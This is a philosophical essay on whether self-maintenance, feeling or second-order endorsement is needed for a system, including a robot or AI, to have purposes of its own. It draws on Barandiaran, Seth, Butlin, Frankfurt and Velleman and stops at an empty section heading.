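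To avoid this, they arrange goals in a hierarchy of means and ends. Suppose you are at a party and want ginger ale in your favourite kind of glass. You need both the drink and the glass, but there are several ways to get each. If the drink isn't in the fridge or the pantry, you stop looking in the house and try a shop, then a café. If every source fails, you give up on ginger ale and look for another way to achieve the goal it served. That might mean drinking iced tea if you were thirsty, or doing something else to make a guest feel welcome if that was your aim.

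A programmer could write this tree in an afternoon, and Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that such hierarchies are common in robotics and psychology, though they regard a strict hierarchy as a simplification because real goals overlap and compete. Their own requirements concern how an action begins, how it proceeds and, above all, how it ends. The action must start because of the goal, so a walk down the street doesn't count as a search for money just because the walker finds a banknote. It must adjust to disturbances and obstacles. After a success, the agent must move on to something else that matters to it. A failure must have consequences, such as a better-aimed second attempt, a different method, or giving up with some frustration or relief that changes what the agent does next. A robot that halts when its task is done may only have reached the end of its instructions, in which case,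 Barandiaran and Rama say, the outcome doesn't matter to the robot.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example of a genuine failure comes from developmental psychology. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A while an infant of eight to twelve months watches, and the infant finds it each time. After at least three trials, the experimenter hides it at place B, again in full view. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often reaches for A. More trials at A make the error more likely, and infants allowed to stand during the B trials do considerably better. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that a habit of reaching to A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. Infants who fail look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to succeed.

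The example is good evidence that habits can override goals, and the effect of standing up is hard to explain if the infant is just mistaken about where the toy is. But it doesn't show whether goals depend on self-maintenance. A designer could give a robot a fading memory of the last hiding place and a motor routine that strengthens with use, and the robot would make the same error with nothing at stake. Barandiaran and Rama also suggest that genuinely purposeful behaviour should show a pattern of fluctuation across timescales known as pink noise. This can be measured, but ordinary electronic components also produce pink noise, so it can't be sufficient for purpose.

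In Barandiaran and Rama's theory, the top of the goal hierarchy is the self-maintenance of the whole web of habits, and the lower goals get their force from what they contribute to it. Powers put inherited set points at the top, and Bach put needs that the designer fixes there.

### Whether a computer could have such purposes

Neither Bich nor Barandiaran and colleagues claim that a purposeful machine is impossible. Bich says that artefacts have purposes only for their designers and users, and Barandiaran and Almendros have since argued that language models fail the three conditions. Both claims concern how present machines are organised. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and allow for agency in networks of neural activity or social habits that sustain themselves as a metabolism does. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes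 that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and thinks that this approach, unlike theories based on intention, can establish the agency of groups and of systems that combine people and machines.

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues make the much stronger claim that no algorithm could fully capture the agency of even a bacterium. An algorithm works on a problem whose possible inputs and moves somebody has already defined. Indefinitely many things could matter to an organism, so it has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. If it did this by following a rule, the rule would need its own list of features to consider, and something would have to select that list. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that picking out what is relevant can't be completely formalised, and that organisms manage it because they build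 themselves and have to keep doing so.

The regress is real, but it might end in something as ordinary as inheritance. A bacterium inherits receptors that respond to a few chemicals and ignore the rest, so nothing in the bacterium has to choose which chemicals to detect. An engineer could likewise decide in advance what a robot's sensors detect, and random variation and selection could revise them over time. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that a simulated evolution also runs in a space of possibilities that the programmer defined, whereas real organisms find uses for things that nobody could have listed beforehand. Their argument doesn't settle whether the physical world contains possibilities outside every such space, which is a question about physics and mathematics as much as biology. Barandiaran and colleagues, who share much of their view of life, are far more optimistic that researchers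 can simulate and synthesise complete minimal organisms.

Even a perfect simulation of an organism might not be an agent, just as a perfect simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. The simulated membrane doesn't hold anything together, and the power supply that keeps the program running doesn't depend on whether the simulated cell finds sugar. This objection doesn't rely on any claim about what algorithms can capture. It also doesn't apply to a machine whose real existence depends on what its programs do, whereas Jaeger and colleagues would deny that computation could give even that machine agency.

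### Self-destruction, and goals that have nothing to do with survival

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts deliberately, but on a literal reading, the definition of agency given by Barandiaran and colleagues implies that he isn't an agent when he does it. They define agency for a particular interaction, and require the system to change that interaction in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that constitute the system. The soldier's leap doesn't help maintain any of the processes that constitute him.

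The words "some of the processes" make room for less sudden cases. A hunger striker weakens her body but keeps up a political commitment that may be central to who she is, and Barandiaran and Rama could say that she is preserving her web of habits while harming her metabolism. She can't preserve those habits for long, because they die with her body. A more natural view would be that only a self-maintaining system can *have* goals, but that some of its goals may conflict with its survival. This fits the soldier, who could care about his friends only because he had lived among them as a creature with needs. But then self-maintenance explains how someone with goals came to exist, and no longer explains why saving his friends counts as a success.

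Goals that are unrelated to survival cause less trouble for this view. Someone who collects stamps has a web of habits that includes visiting dealers and writing to other collectors, and finding a rare stamp helps to maintain that web. This explains much of ordinary life, including why people feel lost when they retire. But it risks explaining too much, because any goal that a person pursues for long becomes part of the web, and pursuing it will then always help to maintain the web. MicroPsi had the same problem when a theorist could add a new need to explain any behaviour.

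Someone who wants to give up smoking is a better test, because she is trying to destroy one of her own habits. Barandiaran and Rama can say that smoking conflicts with the rest of her life, and that her web of habits as a whole does better without it. But suppose smoking fits her life perfectly, since all her friends smoke and she writes best with a cigarette, and she wants to stop only because she now thinks it wrong to support the tobacco industry. Stopping would disrupt nearly everything she does. If the goal is still hers, its authority doesn't come from preserving her present web of habits.

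### A robot that earns its keep

A hypothetical delivery robot has nobody looking after it. It earns 12 credits a day carrying parcels, pays 5 for electricity and saves 4 for repairs. If its battery stays empty for a week, its memory decays beyond recovery. When demand falls and it earns only 8, it can't cover its costs. It starts charging at night, when electricity costs 3. This leaves it one credit a day after expenses, so it survives.

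The robot seems to meet the normativity condition, since earning too little is bad for it whether or not anyone else minds. Delivering a parcel now has one purpose for the customer and another for the robot. The robot also changes its own interaction with the world by choosing its routes and charging times. The individuality condition is harder to meet. The motors let the robot earn the money that replaces the battery, and the battery drives the motors, so these processes sustain each other. But a factory makes the parts and a mechanic fits them. By the criterion of mutual dependence, a mechanic with plenty of other customers belongs to the robot's environment, as plants belong to a cow's, because the mechanic doesn't depend on the robot. On Bich's stricter account, a living system generates some of its own constraints from within. A robot that printed and fitted its own gears would come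 closer to this, though it's unclear how many gears it would have to print.

Some bacteria survive for years as spores with almost no metabolism and then revive. This weakens an objection Jonas might raise, that a robot with an empty battery can be started again while an animal that stops is dead. The more important difference may be that a robot's steel frame would last for decades on a shelf, while nearly everything in a cell would fall apart without constant work. Partly for this reason, some roboticists propose building machines from soft, easily damaged materials, though they also hope that such machines would have feelings.

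If the delivery robot does qualify, the sufficiency claim is still false on this view, but engineers could build what the view requires. They would keep the set points, the goal hierarchy and the self-model, and the self-model would be useful for tracking wear. They would also have to make the robot's existence depend on how well these work.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that whether something is a mental state or an agent depends on the causal role its parts play, whatever they are made of. They can ask about a second robot, identical to the first, whose manufacturer has secretly signed a contract to pay its bills and repair anything that breaks. The second robot keeps the same accounts and also starts charging at night when its earnings fall. It seems odd that a contract that has not yet affected the robot could deprive it of purposes.

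A defender of the self-maintenance view can reply that needing to maintain oneself is also a matter of causal roles. Barandiaran and colleagues require that what an agent does helps to determine whether it continues to exist, regardless of whether it is made of protein or steel, and the second robot doesn't meet this requirement. On this reply, the functionalist has considered only the part of the relevant organisation inside the controller and has left out the loop that runs through the world and back to the controller's own survival.

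The reply answers the charge of prejudice against machines, but it has awkward consequences for people. Suppose a patient in intensive care depends on equipment and staff for breathing, feeding and blood filtering, and spends the afternoon dictating a letter to her daughter. She is pursuing a goal, though nothing she does that afternoon helps to keep her alive. Her cells still maintain themselves, but they would do so if she were unconscious, so their self-maintenance can't be what makes the letter her purpose. Barandiaran and Rama would point to her web of habits and attachments, which the letter helps to sustain. But if that is enough, a machine with a guaranteed power supply could also have purposes, provided that its learned routines strengthened with use, depended on one another and would fade without practice. Such a machine would need a more demanding kind of learning than the sufficiency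 claim mentions, but its survival wouldn't need to be at stake.

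## The view that nothing matters to a system that cannot feel

The intensive-care patient dictating a letter to her daughter is a much easier case for someone who thinks purposes depend on feeling. She loves her daughter and would be unhappy if the letter got lost, whatever is keeping her alive. On this view, Jonas was right to connect need with feeling, and the theorists who developed his idea of self-maintenance left out feeling, which was the part that mattered.

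The argument against the sufficiency claim has four steps:

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if some outcome would be good or bad for it.
2. An outcome can be good or bad for a system only if the system can feel.
3. A system can regulate itself without feeling anything.
4. So regulation is not enough to give a system a purpose of its own.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is only about regulation. The sufficiency claim also includes a goal hierarchy and a self-model, so a critic must also show that a system could have those without feeling anything.

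### Where opponents disagree

Cyberneticists, and interpretivists such as Dennett, hold that a system can have a purpose even if nothing is good or bad for it. They can agree that a torpedo is no better off for hitting a ship and still say that it turns in order to hit the ship.

Those who ground purpose in self-maintenance deny that good and bad require feeling. Drought is bad for an oak, and people say so without imagining that the oak feels thirsty. One reply is that drought is bad for an oak only in the way rust is bad for a car. But some harms to people also go unfelt. If a man's friends secretly despise him, many people would say this is bad for him even if he never finds out. The argument allows for this, because it requires only that he can feel. But then his capacity for feeling explains why things can be bad for him at all, but not why his friends' contempt is. The self-maintenance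 view had the same problem with the soldier and the grenade.

According to a widely endorsed view in ethics, any being with pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences has interests that count morally (Williams 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). This view makes feeling sufficient for having interests, but the argument that nothing matters to a system that cannot feel requires feeling to be necessary.

It is hard to deny that regulation can occur without feeling. A thermostat regulates temperature, and the philosopher Matthias Michel points out that people under general anaesthesia still digest food, fight infections and breathe. He was replying to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) is probably the most developed case for connecting consciousness with life. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence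 and biological naturalism"* quotes Michel's reply and several others.

Some people think that feeling is more common than this suggests. Seth describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives it a reading of its own condition, which is a physical basis for feeling. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, today's reinforcement-learning programs matter morally, though probably less than insects do. Neither view implies that a thermostat feels anything.

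Theories on which a self-model produces consciousness pose a more serious challenge. According to attention schema theory, which Seth also discusses, consciousness results from a system's model of how it controls its own attention. If that is right, adding the right self-model to a regulator would also make it conscious, and the critic's example of a system with all three ingredients and no experience might be impossible. The experience might still be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so the critic could ask what makes it feel good or bad.

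### Feeling and the regulation of a living body

Seth's answer starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its guesses when they are wrong. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals indicate 36.4. It could remove the error by changing the prediction to 36.4, as it would revise a guess about what it is seeing. Or it could keep the prediction as a set point and make the body shiver until the temperature reaches 37. Seth calls the first kind of inference epistemic and the second instrumental.

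He thinks this explains why emotions present things as going well or badly, while vision presents objects in space. On his view, the predictions behind emotions serve to keep the body alive rather than to find out what is there. The brain has to do much of this regulation in advance. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, use dodgeball as an example. At rest, a reflex slows the heart when blood pressure rises. During the game, the brain has to override this reflex and let both heart rate and blood pressure rise, or the muscles will soon tire. Sennesh and colleagues suggest that the brain uses signals from inside the body to track how efficiently it is meeting such demands.

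So far this explains why feelings are good or bad in creatures that are already conscious. Seth also defends biological naturalism, the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that even individual neurons regulate themselves to stay intact, and may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If what a brain does is inseparable from what it is made of in this way, we can't assume that a computer could do whatever makes a brain conscious. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. He doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based.

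In his reply, Leonard Dung states the argument in a general form: consciousness requires some feature that only living systems have, so only living systems are conscious. Seth suggests several candidates for the feature, including self-production and the minimisation of free energy. Dung objects that Seth gives no reason to think consciousness requires any of them. Michel's examples strengthen this objection, since a person under anaesthesia has a self-producing body and feels nothing. Seth could answer that consciousness arises only when an organism combines many signals about its body and surroundings to coordinate what it does to survive. But consciousness would then depend mainly on this combining, and he would need a further argument that a machine can't do it.

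Other critics doubt that the features belong only to living things. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes an AI system that he thinks would count as minimally self-producing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, observes that engineers already design AI using the free energy principle and build computer chips that work in continuous time, as neurons do. He argues that if biological naturalists name a feature, an engineer may soon build it, and that if they then move to another, they will always be relying on whatever machines happen to lack.

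The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts biological naturalism but thinks prediction is the wrong basis for it (*Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, 2025). A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, catching passing prey. He would meet fewer surprises if he stayed there, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave and face the risks outside to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and succeed only if others of their species do so at the same time. A coral never registers whether it timed the release well. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception serves action, rather than action serving perception.

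The coral is also awkward for the argument from feeling, because it can succeed or fail without ever feeling the difference. A defender could reasonably reply that good timing benefits the coral's descendants and not the coral, but would then have to give up the ordinary biological idea that reproducing is one of the things an organism is trying to do.

Seth's article gives critics of the sufficiency claim only limited support. He counts goal-directed planning as a form of intelligence and thinks intelligent behaviour could in principle occur without consciousness. Even if he is right that computers of the present kind feel nothing, they may still have goals.

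### Robots that can be damaged

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a way to build machines with something like feelings. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they object that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't say whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have its own higher goal of preserving itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they regard feelings as signals that something needs repair, so a machine that isn't vulnerable doesn't need them. They proposed using soft robotics for the materials and deep learning for the computation.

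Suppose a robot hand has a soft skin full of strain sensors, and the skin tears at 80 per cent strain. The hand closes on a broken bottle, the strain rises from 10 to 60 per cent, and the robot lets go. The next time it sees broken glass, it uses tongs. The strain signal is a drive, and it protects the robot from real damage.

It is much less clear that the signal is a feeling. The blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes Man and Damasio as saying that today's robots don't represent their internal state in a way that would let them "experience that state in a mental space". This describes what robots lack, but not how vulnerability would provide it. A hard-skinned hand could receive the same signals and let go of the bottle in the same way. Man and Damasio could reply that only the soft hand has anything to lose. That would show that the soft hand has a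 need, which is already part of the self-maintenance view, but not that it feels the need.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposes a more specific function for feeling. According to Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, he thinks feeling lets an animal choose between several needs when it can't be sure what will happen. This would explain why feeling is useful, but MicroPsi also ranks its needs and chooses between them under uncertainty. Solms would have to show that the choice requires experience and not just a ranking.

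Since 2019, researchers have built some systems that are soft, vulnerable and partly alive. Seth describes xenobots and anthrobots, small clusters of frog or human cells that organise themselves and behave in ways the same cells normally don't. For example, human windpipe cells, which usually stay in place, form clusters that move around. Seth doesn't yet see a direct connection with consciousness. Even a much more capable machine of this kind wouldn't settle whether Man and Damasio are right unless someone could tell whether its signals were felt.

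### What a state must do to feel good or bad

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets consciousness aside and asks what else a valenced experience, one that feels good or bad, requires. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he proposed that the state must pick out something, such as an action, a situation or an object, and motivate the system to treat it as good or bad. For example, pain from touching a bruise makes you stop touching it, and pleasure at a view makes you keep looking or come back another day. Butlin contrasts these with a trained habit of turning left at a junction. Arriving at the junction causes the turn, but turning left doesn't treat the junction as good or bad. He adds, more tentatively, that a valenced experience feeds into further thinking rather than causing action directly.

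Some systems that learn from rewards meet these conditions and others don't. Take a simple network that receives a maze as input and turns left with a probability of 0.6. It turns left and gets a reward, and the training program raises that probability to 0.65. The reward came after the network had finished processing the maze, so it made no difference to that processing. Butlin assumes that any experience in which the network evaluated its input would have to occur during the processing, and concludes that it had no such experience.

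In algorithm distillation, by contrast, a network's input includes a record of its earlier observations, actions and rewards. If the record shows that turning left has failed three times, the network can turn right without further training. Here a reward can affect how the network treats the action that led to it, so Butlin's objection doesn't apply. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has a network that estimates how good a possible future position would be, and the program becomes more likely to make moves that lead to positions with higher estimates. This resembles imagining an outcome and finding it attractive, and it happens after training. Butlin is more doubtful about a deep Q-network, which gives each available action a score. If left scores 0.4 and right scores 0.7, the evaluation is already complete, so he thinks the scores are more like an urge to act than a feeling about anything.

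None of this shows that AlphaGo enjoys a good position, since Butlin also requires the state to be conscious. He also doesn't think the list is finished. Williams, who examines similar claims about language models, points out that philosophers disagree even about what pleasant and unpleasant states do in humans, and that it is unclear which of their effects are essential and which are peculiar to us.

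Butlin rejects the idea that only a living, self-maintaining system could have valenced experiences. Animals have them about mating, which does not keep the animal alive, and he thinks a machine could copy the internal processes involved. Seth would probably dispute the claim about machines, because he doubts that anyone can copy what matters in those processes without copying much of the living material.

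### Acting without feeling

People sometimes evaluate things and act on the evaluation without any feeling that they can report. Pober's *Non-Experiential Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Nobody reported a significant change in how they felt. But thirsty people who had seen happy faces then poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a control group did, and those who had seen angry faces poured less. In a second experiment, people sipped the drink and rated it tastier and worth more money after seeing happy faces. In another study, people worked for sums of money shown to them only subliminally, and larger sums produced more activity in brain areas associated with motivation.

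Pober uses these results to argue against the theory that feeling first evolved to give animals a common scale for comparing their options, which the house with a thermostat and a battery lacked. Pober thinks reward learning could have provided such a scale earlier. If an animal expects a berry to be worth 5 and the berry turns out to be worth 8, the difference raises the value the animal stores for berries. A feeling passes, so it can't by itself preserve that value until the animal finds another berry.

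The experiments are good evidence that a particular evaluation can guide action without being felt, although participants might have had a slight feeling they didn't notice. They are weaker evidence about a system that never feels anything, because every participant was conscious and presumably felt their thirst, even if they didn't feel the effect of the faces. A defender of the argument can say that unconscious evaluations count as a person's own only because that person can feel.

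This defence isn't enough in the case of minimal agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, observe that bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from harm, apparently without awareness, and conclude that basic agency doesn't require consciousness. They do think that a being's interests count morally only if it is conscious. They also deny that present AI systems have even basic agency, but their reason is that designers give these systems fixed objectives, not that the systems feel nothing.

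The argument doesn't clearly apply to intentional agency either. Butlin's earlier paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* holds that programs which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons, and its reasoning doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. To exclude such programs, one would have to hold that a desire is partly a tendency to feel pleased or disappointed. This is plausible for many human desires, but someone who locks the door every night wants the house to be secure and may feel nothing about it.

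The argument is strongest against the claim that the three ingredients give a system reflective agency. When a person asks whether an ambition is worth having, she is usually asking whether she really cares about it, and it is hard to see what caring would be for a system to which nothing could feel good or bad. But a program could check whether its goals conflict and drop one without feeling anything. If reflection requires only that kind of consistency, the argument doesn't apply to reflective agency either, and an unfeeling system could have every grade of agency without anything mattering to it.

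## The view that agents must endorse their own desires

A program can make its goals consistent by dropping one of two that conflict, without having a view about which it should act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that having such views distinguishes persons from other creatures that act. He didn't deny that animals act, so his account is best read as an account of reflective agency.

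He starts by distinguishing first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He may still have no wish to take it, and he might even make sure that he couldn't.

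Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He defines a person's will as the desire that moves them to act, or would if they acted. A man who wants his will to be the desire to concentrate on his work has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Unlike the doctor, he must already have that first-order desire, because he couldn't coherently want it to move him if he didn't have it.

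### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three people with the same irresistible addiction. One of them, the unwilling addict, wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his own, but he can still say that the force moving him isn't really his, because he has sided with the other desire.

The second addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

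Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he didn't want his craving to move him. But Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

### What a control hierarchy leaves out

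In Powers's control hierarchy, a higher loop that keeps a car in its lane sets the target heading for a lower loop that steers. The higher loop doesn't need to represent the lower loop, or the fact that the lower loop steers toward that target. If a gust of wind blew the car back to the middle of the lane, the higher loop's error would disappear just the same.

The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to be what keeps him off the drug. If he stays clean for a week only because his dealer is away, he has not had the will he wants, since he would have taken the drug if he could. In control terms, the controlled variable is which of his desires moves him, and its set point is the desire to abstain. To control this variable, a system needs a self-model that represents its drives and shows which one determines its behavior, as well as a goal about which one should.

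A system could therefore have a goal hierarchy and a self-model and still be a wanton. The house in the first section ranks its battery above its temperature when the charge is low, and it can test its own heater, but it has no goal about which drive should control the heater. MicroPsi chooses between urges by their strength and the chance of satisfying them, which doesn't provide such a goal either. On Frankfurt's view, a self-model and a goal hierarchy are enough only if the self-model tracks the system's motives and a higher goal is about those motives.

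Frankfurt asks for little beyond this connection. A person must be rational enough to become critically aware of their own will, but their second-order volitions don't have to be moral or even carefully considered. They don't have to involve a struggle either. Frankfurt observes that some people who want to be kind act from kindness without any effort at self-control.

### Only another desire

Suppose the addict's desire for the drug has strength 0.7 and his desire to abstain has strength 0.5. A second-order volition that adds 0.1 to the desire to abstain won't stop him, but one that adds 0.3 will. In both cases the volition affects the outcome just as a stronger first-order desire to abstain would. Frankfurt also says the unwilling addict's volition represents where he stands even when he takes the drug, so its authority can't come from its strength.

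In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks what gives second-order volitions their authority. They are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could have a second-order volition and not care whether it prevailed. Perhaps the addict wants to be moved by the desire to abstain only because his family has nagged him for years, and he would like to be rid of that wish too. If his volition needs the support of a third-order volition before it counts as what he really wants, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end.

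Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He admitted that only common sense and fatigue stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but argued that their stopping need not be arbitrary. If the man at his desk is wholly committed to being moved by his desire to concentrate, he can rightly say that there is no further question about whether he wants that commitment.

But someone can decide that there are no more questions while some remain unanswered. Watson replies that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, stopping there is arbitrary. If the commitment itself has the authority, the authority doesn't come from the order of the desire. People could also commit themselves directly to a course of action, without a desire about a desire. Watson thinks this is what they usually do. They ask what is most worth doing, and their reasons for doing it are also reasons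 to want the corresponding desire to be the one they act on.

The regress matters for Frankfurt because he needs the highest volition to explain why one side of a conflict is the person's own. Any real system has a highest level, and Powers's hierarchy of set points is no exception. This doesn't stop his controllers from working, and he needed the highest set points only to explain what the organism does.

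### Where the regress might stop

Frankfurt's later answer, in essays published in 1987 and 1992, was wholeheartedness. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to try to change it. Satisfaction is a condition of her whole mind and not a further desire, so it doesn't need further endorsement.

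A machine could meet this condition by organisation alone. Even a thermostat with its dial glued in place has no tendency to change its set point. Frankfurt excludes such cases by requiring that the absence of any urge to change result from the person's understanding of her own condition. A machine would therefore need a process that examined its drives and volitions, could revise them, and left them as they were. The sufficiency claim does not include such a process, but the process is still a form of organisation. But a person might look at her life and be too depressed to want any of it to change, and it is hard to believe that this makes her desires more her own.

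Watson proposes that people have two sources of motivation. Their *valuational system* produces judgements about what is best to do, all things considered, while their *motivational system* is whatever moves them to act. The two overlap a great deal, but people can also want things they don't value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing good in injuring his opponent, not even a slight good outweighed by other considerations. Watson similarly describes a kleptomaniac's stealing as unfree, because the desire to steal operates independently of what the kleptomaniac judges worth doing.

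On this view, the regress stops because people can reject one value only from the standpoint of others, so they can't step back from all their values at once. But people can also feel alienated from some of their values, and they can know that they must have a standpoint without knowing which one to have. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that unless there are reasons for holding these values, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values.

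An engineer could easily give a machine two rankings of the same options, one for judging and one for acting, but that wouldn't be enough to make either a ranking of what is good. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would, in a calm and honest moment, put forward as defining a good and defensible life. To pass this test, a machine would have to represent some things as good and be able to defend them. Whether organisation alone can produce that depends on how the dispute over intentional agency is resolved, so Watson's test is much harder to pass than Frankfurt's.

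The philosopher Michael Bratman looks for the missing authority in plans. Metapsychology's review of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* quotes his claim that intentions are under pressure to be consistent in a way that ordinary desires aren't. You can want to spend Saturday evening both at a party and at home, but you can't sensibly intend both. Once you decide on the party, you also need to work out how to get there, and you stop considering invitations that clash with it.

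A policy is a general plan of this sort, and Bratman calls some policies self-governing because they concern which desires to treat as reasons. For example, a manager might wish for revenge but have a policy of giving that wish no weight when she decides how to deal with a colleague. On Bratman's view, such policies represent where she stands because they connect what she does over months and years, much as memory and intention do in theories of personal identity descended from John Locke. This role gives the policies their authority, so they don't need the support of a higher-order desire.

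Of the four repairs, this is the one a machine could most clearly satisfy by organisation alone. Bratman explains self-government through attitudes and what they do, and software can already keep plans consistent and work out the means to an end. But a man might follow his father's rules for decades after he has stopped believing in them, and the rules would connect the parts of his life very effectively. Bratman also requires that a person be satisfied with her policy, which roughly means that no other such policy challenges it, but the man could have serious doubts without having a rival policy. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman also asks whether the norms of planning would survive a planner's own reflection, which suggests he doesn't think it is enough for people to happen to follow them.

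*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes Christine Korsgaard's claim that we constitute ourselves as agents by choosing in accordance with the principles of practical reason, especially moral principles. She draws on Plato's comparison of the soul with a city. Citizens pushing in different directions don't act as a city, but they can if they make decisions under a constitution. Tamar Schapiro similarly thinks the comparison is about how to unify the sources of authority within a person, so that whatever she does carries the authority of the whole person.

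This stops the regress by denying that an agent already exists whose endorsement the desires need. It also raises the question of who chooses before the agent exists. Korsgaard compares an agent to a living thing, which exists only by continually remaking itself, so neither the living thing nor the remaking comes first.

A machine that settled its conflicts by general rules would have something like a constitution. But Korsgaard also requires an agent to choose because it accepts the principle, and to be able to step back and ask whether it should accept it, so executing a rule isn't enough. Organisation alone would be enough only if accepting a principle is itself a matter of organisation. A functionalist would say it is, but a Kantian like Korsgaard would want to see that shown.

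Korsgaard's view also has trouble accounting for bad actions. If acting well is what makes someone a unified agent, it is hard to see how a person who knowingly acts badly is fully responsible for what she does. Fritz McDonald objects that Korsgaard can't adequately account for responsibility for wrong or irrational actions, and prefers Frankfurt's approach for that reason. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug because he endorses his desire for it, even though that desire may be ruining him.

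### The disappearing agent

A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but he loses his temper and they part for good. Later he realises that an unconscious desire to end the friendship had shaped what he said. That desire and a belief about how to satisfy it caused his words, but he may feel that they came from his resentment and not from him.

J. David Velleman used this case in 1992 against what he calls the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief together cause a person's behaviour. According to Velleman, the story describes events inside a person but gives the person nothing to do. He described the problem as that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*).

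Velleman looks for the agent among the mind's states and events, not in a further cause outside them. He wants a mental state that does what we expect the agent to do, which is to consider competing motives and support one of them. It can't be a state that the person might examine and reject, because she would then be judging it from a standpoint outside it. This excludes volitions, values and policies, but not the motive to act for reasons. Anyone who questioned that motive would be looking for a reason to keep it or give it up, and so would still be acting on it.

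In the addict's case, this motive might add 0.3 to the desire to abstain, just as the volition did. But the volition always favours abstaining, whereas the motive to act for reasons favours whichever option the addict has more reason to choose. If he learned that the drug was the only treatment for an infection that was killing him, the motive would add 0.3 to the desire to take it. This is an advantage over a fixed preference between desires, and it helps to explain why one might think of the motive as the agent and not as another competing motive.

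Velleman thinks reasons are considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who does it, so the self-model helps to motivate action. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of his book of the same name, describes his view that people's central motive is a desire for self-knowledge, which they satisfy mainly by acting so as to make their beliefs about themselves true. Someone who expects to walk home after work and then does so knows what he is doing, because he is doing what he expected. In *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman adds that thinking of yourself as shy or as interested in jazz can help to make you so.

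In control terms, Velleman's view is that the self-model supplies the set point and the person acts to match it. An engineer could build this by making a machine that predicts its own behaviour and prefers actions it can predict and explain. This is another way to join a self-model to a goal through organisation alone.

However, an addict who sees himself as a hopeless case can make sense of taking the drug. Velleman's account seems to depend on two different motives. The first is to act for some reason, and nobody can lose it without ceasing to be an agent. The second is to act for the *best* reasons, which would explain how an agent takes sides when its motives conflict. But people can lose the second motive, at least for a while, and still act.

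Jennifer Hornsby thinks that adding another motive can't help, because the standard story has already left out the human being. She imagines a woman called Jane who has a complete account of the nerve impulses involved in raising an arm, except that it never mentions the person whose arm it is. Jane can explain how the arm rises, but can't find anyone raising it. Hornsby holds that a person raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it and exercises her capacity to do so, and it rises because she tries. This account refers to the person throughout, so it does not reduce her to the states inside her. Derk Pereboom is cautiously sympathetic to this general kind of argument, which he distinguishes from a similar one about free will.

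If Hornsby is right, the sufficiency claim locates agency in the wrong place, because inspecting set points, a goal hierarchy and a self-model will no more reveal an agent than inspecting neurons will. Her argument doesn't settle whether a whole robot could have a capacity to act. It also doesn't explain why the man with the old friend feels less like the author of his words than someone who chooses to end a friendship, which is the difference Velleman wanted to explain.

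### A recovery assistant

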